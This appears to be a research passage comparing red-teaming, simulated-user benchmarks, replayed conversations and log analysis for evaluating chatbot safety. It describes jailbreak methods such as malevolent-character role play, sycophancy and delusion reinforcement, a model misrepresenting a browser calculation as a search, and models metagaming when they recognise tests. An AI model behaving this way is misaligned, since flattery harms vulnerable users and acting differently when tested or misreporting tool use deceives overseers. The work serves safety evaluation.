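In a typical red-teaming exercise, the organisers choose target behaviours, testers try to elicit them in conversation with the system, and graders judge the replies. Developers then use the results to retrain the model or decide whether to release it.

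*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic. The researchers asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and gave them only a short list of example topics. Each worker wrote down a plan and then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two possible replies, which gave the researchers data for training safer models. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers considered about 35% of the 38,961 attacks successful.

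The 35% figure applies to people who were trying to cause trouble, and it depends on who they were. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template, such as asking for an insulting term that starts with a given letter, because most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations.

Grading the attacks was no easier than grading in log studies. For 1,000 of the attacks, three other workers rated the attacker's success in addition to the attacker's own rating. Fleiss' kappa among all four was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. It rose to 0.55 without the attacker's rating.

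Given such open instructions, the workers also missed some kinds of attack. The models had learned some programming, but no worker asked for malicious code. Anthropic's staff could get harmful replies from one model by asking it to play a malevolent character, but none of the workers tried this.

Red-teaming for harmful content can also reward evasiveness. The version that workers found hardest to attack tended to avoid harm by being evasive. The careers study would have counted an evasive answer to a reasonable question as a misalignment.

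### Simulated users

Many current red-teaming exercises replace the human tester with a language model. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes one such test, created by the AI researcher Sam Paech. The model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The test is gentler than a deliberate attack because the simulated user asks for help with its ideas and doesn't try to break the system's rules.

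Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, adapted Spiral-Bench to test GPT-4o and GPT-5 in autumn 2025. The exercise had four steps:

1. The researchers chose eight behaviours to grade. Four were bad (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four were good (pushing back, calming the conversation, steering it to safer topics and suggesting outside help).
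2. They took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur.
3. Kimi K2 continued each conversation for 20 turns. The researchers ran every opening message with both models, once through the ChatGPT website and once through the API, the connection that software developers use.
4. Two research assistants and a GPT-5 grader marked each behaviour they saw in a reply and gave it a strength from 1 to 3.

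The study produced 56 conversations with 1,120 replies. The two assistants' grades for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each assistant's grades agreed better with the GPT-5 grader's than with the other assistant's. The main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more bad behaviour on the website than through the API, but the gap was smaller. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that automated tests, most of which use the API, can make a chatbot look better or worse than the version people use.

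Test results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in early October and compared the results with Spiral-Bench results from mid-August on the same 14 openings. In August, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. OpenAI may have changed the model, which would fit its report that GPT-5 handled mental health conversations much better in October than in August.

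Results reported for "GPT-5" may come from different versions of the model. The Decoder lists GPT-5 among the two safest models on Spiral-Bench that summer, with a score above 86, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. A difference in versions could explain why GPT-5's high score seems to contradict the poor August result, since Kirgis and colleagues tested the version built for ordinary chat.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

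OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how it passed the company's checks.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

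Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and favourable numbers, and it released the update.

OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause GPT-4o's sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

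OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI counted about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time, so even a few days exposed many people to the problem.

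The trial also failed to reveal the problem, even though real people were using the update. It measured whether they liked the replies, and sycophantic replies are easy to like. Users in the Claude study likewise gave above-average approval to conversations that could disempower them. Coding a few hundred of the trial conversations for flattery and bad advice might have shown OpenAI the problem before the full release.

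Ordinary red-teaming might not have helped either. OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, but a sycophantic model harms users who aren't trying to misuse it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it.

The account shows that a company can detect within days a fault that its tests missed. It isn't evidence that log coding found the fault, because it doesn't say whether anyone systematically read conversations that weekend.

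OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release evaluations and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes should catch another sycophantic update, but the next fault may be one that no evaluation tests for yet.

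### Delusions in simulated and real conversations

Researchers have studied how chatbots reinforce delusions by using simulated users, by analyzing donated logs, and by replaying parts of those logs to newer models, which makes this failure a good one for comparing the methods.

| | Simulated users | Donated logs | Replayed logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the user's messages | A language model | People who reported harm | The same people, answering an older chatbot |
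| Length | 20 turns in Spiral-Bench | About 82 messages per conversation on average | Up to 20 messages, with longer histories in a separate test |
| Can it compare models fairly? | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Can it show what happened to the user? | No | Partly | No |

Simulated users let researchers compare models because every model gets the same character and opening message. In one such comparison, on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The donated logs can't support this kind of comparison because people who had already spent months with GPT-4o may have brought their delusions to GPT-5. About 90% of the chatbot messages in those logs came from GPT-4o and the rest from GPT-5.

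Simulated tests also provide some evidence about whether the problem extends beyond the 19 users who donated logs. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) put eight models through 16 simulated conversations of 12 turns and found that all of them tended to perpetuate delusions. The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on something peculiar to the donors. But because the researchers chose the scenarios, the results don't show how many real users encounter it.

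A simulated user has no life outside the conversation. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to seek help. The user finally said it was calling a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then in hospital, and kept chatting throughout. GPT-5 went along with this. The grader could credit GPT-5 for suggesting help, but the test couldn't show whether a real person would have called the crisis line.

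The length of a test also affects its results. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often afterwards, while GPT-5 suggested it more and more often towards the end. Their totals over 20 turns were similar, but a four-turn test would have favoured GPT-4o. A 20-turn test may be misleading in the same way about conversations that last hundreds of messages.

When Moore and colleagues replayed excerpts with another 100 messages of history in front of them, the rate of delusional behaviour rose by about four percentage points. Expressions of attachment and similar behaviour rose by about six points, and replies that discouraged harm fell by about four. These estimates allow for how often the chatbot's earlier messages showed the same behaviour.

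Replaying the same excerpts also showed that newer models aren't always safer. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of replies, and the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so in about 50%, though GPT-5.4 did better than all three. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies where the researchers looked for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4 and 25.0% for the original chatbots.

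The models in the replays had to continue conversations in which an older chatbot had already encouraged the delusion. Moore and colleagues note that a newer model might never have reached that point on its own. The results therefore best describe what happens when a user switches models partway through such a conversation, or when the provider replaces the model without the user's involvement.

### Models that recognise a test

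Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also had a model check GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested on its alignment, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how its overseers would judge it. The table compares real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and two kinds of purpose-built test. "Scheming" tests check for hidden aims, and "reward hacking" tests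 check for cheating on tasks.

| | Real conversations | Replays | Scheming tests | Reward hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The first row shows that the model, when asked, could easily tell these tests from real use, often because of their format, such as a prompt that looked like an exam question. It thought about being tested much less often when it wasn't asked. Even these lower rates could matter, because Williams and colleagues found that awareness of being tested was more often judged to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in replays. The last two rows include only awareness that the model put into words.

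Nobody has reported similar figures for Spiral-Bench, so its scores could be too favourable by an unknown amount. Real conversations reduce the problem but may not remove it. To protect participants, Moore and colleagues replaced real names with invented ones, some with professional titles, and a casual chat in which someone uses their full name and title could look staged.

Red-teaming results can change if the model suspects it is being tested, and making simulated users more realistic can't fully solve this problem. Logs have an advantage here because they record replies that real users received, whether or not the model thought it was being tested.

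### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI tries to get some of this realism before release with production evaluations, which are tests built from real conversations. In the version that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, they take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A model searches these replies for unfamiliar faults, and graders count the familiar ones. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the fault rates.

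The researchers tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated their software after the release. They analysed the other three releases retrospectively.

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that have caused bad replies in the past. Both methods made predictions in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7, about what guessing would achieve. This makes sense, because a model's performance on the worst cases is weak evidence of how often such cases arise.

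The replays did less well when compared with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average. Many rates had hardly changed, which favoured the simple forecast. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays were closer in eight. They are therefore most useful when a release changes behaviour, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

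The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic but presented this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. Kirgis and colleagues had a similar problem when the same model behaved differently on the website and through the API.

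An automated search of replays would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, was released. This is encouraging evidence that the method can find new faults, but it comes from one fairly common fault, found in hindsight.

Accurate forecasts also don't prove that the graders are right. A grader that misses subtle condescension will miss it both before and after release, so the predicted and observed rates can still match. A match shows that replays resemble real use as measured by the graders, and people would still have to check the coding.

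It's unclear whether the method would have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll list for a closely related analysis include emotional reliance and mental health, but not sycophancy. The open search for new faults might have found it. But each replay contains only one new reply, so it can't show how a user responds to flattery or where the conversation goes next. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, though those estimates were for faults a grader can see in a single reply.

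Replays are harder still when a model acts on files or websites, because a new action needs a realistic result and the test must not touch live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees. At first, a model that compared the simulated version with the real one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the matching code and other aids.

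### Rare failures, causes and right answers

Random samples of logs are poor at finding very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. If these failures are independent, a sample of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 30 million. Red-teamers can set up the dangerous situation directly and repeat it. Logs can still reveal rare failures that nobody thought to test, but only if enough people use the system and someone can recognise the failure.

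Testers can also isolate causes more easily. They can check for gender bias with paired questions that differ only in the user's sex, whereas women and men in a log may also ask different things. Even in a test, control weakens as a conversation goes on, because a simulated user responds to what the chatbot says and the two conversations diverge. Replaying a fixed history avoids this, but then the user's messages can't respond to the model being tested.

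A tester who invents a scenario usually knows the right answer. If a simulated user claims to have found hidden messages in weather reports, the claim is false because the researchers made it up. A coder who reads a real user's complaint that a colleague is spying on them can't be sure whether it is true. But inventing the scenario doesn't help when grading the response requires expertise. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, workers asked for instructions to make drugs and weapons, and the researchers doubted that the workers could tell whether the answers would work.

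### Privacy, access and cost

Red-team conversations are invented, so they contain no users' secrets, and the testers have agreed to take part. They may still have to read disturbing material, so Ganguli and colleagues gave warnings, let reviewers skip conversations and surveyed them about how they felt. Log research puts the main burden on users, who may have written about an illness or a marriage without imagining that a researcher would read it.

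Protecting those users changes what researchers can study. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people whose settings allowed it, and they excluded temporary chats, which some people presumably choose for their most private questions. Moore and colleagues had eight people check excerpts for identifying details, and they share the checked versions only under a data use agreement. The longer histories made the chatbots behave worse, but Moore and colleagues don't share them because they couldn't reliably anonymise them.

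Outsiders can red-team any chatbot they can open an account with, as Kirgis and colleagues did. They usually can't do so before release unless the company lets them, and they rarely have access to its logs. Public conversations can partly substitute for those logs. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to each of three models, their estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Outsiders' estimates would be somewhat less accurate, because some of the graders used the models' private reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

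WildChat is a much poorer substitute when a chatbot uses tools or carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for faults connected with such work as for other faults. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had only one or two user messages, so WildChat would also be poorly suited to studying delusions that develop over weeks.

For a general ranking of models, though, the source of the conversations may matter less than expected. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat users. For 11 models, the ranking nearly matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to test for serious misalignment (a rank correlation of 0.97). One possible explanation is that models that behave well in everyday chats are also safer when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also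 suggest that ordinary faults, such as false claims, could drive both rankings. If so, a good overall Petri score is weaker evidence about the rare failures Petri was built to find.

Neither method is always cheaper. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and at those rates all their attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages. Simulated users are cheap when software runs the whole test, but Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy every message to and from the ChatGPT website, which helps explain why they stopped at 56 conversations. Running a tool like Clio on stored conversations costs very little, but only a company that already has them can do it. For outsiders, the main expense is finding people willing to donate their conversations and making those conversations safe to use.

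### Users who are testing the system

Logs and red-teaming can overlap, because some users test chatbots for fun. GPT-5.2 mistook 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests, and these mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In the careers log, people told the chatbot to enable developer mode.

Users who test a chatbot for their own amusement make failure rates from logs harder to interpret. An insulting reply to someone who spent ten messages provoking the chatbot is a real failure, but a jobseeker with a genuine question may never see one like it. A study should therefore report these conversations separately where it can identify them. They are still worth reading, since these users may try things that no paid tester would think of.
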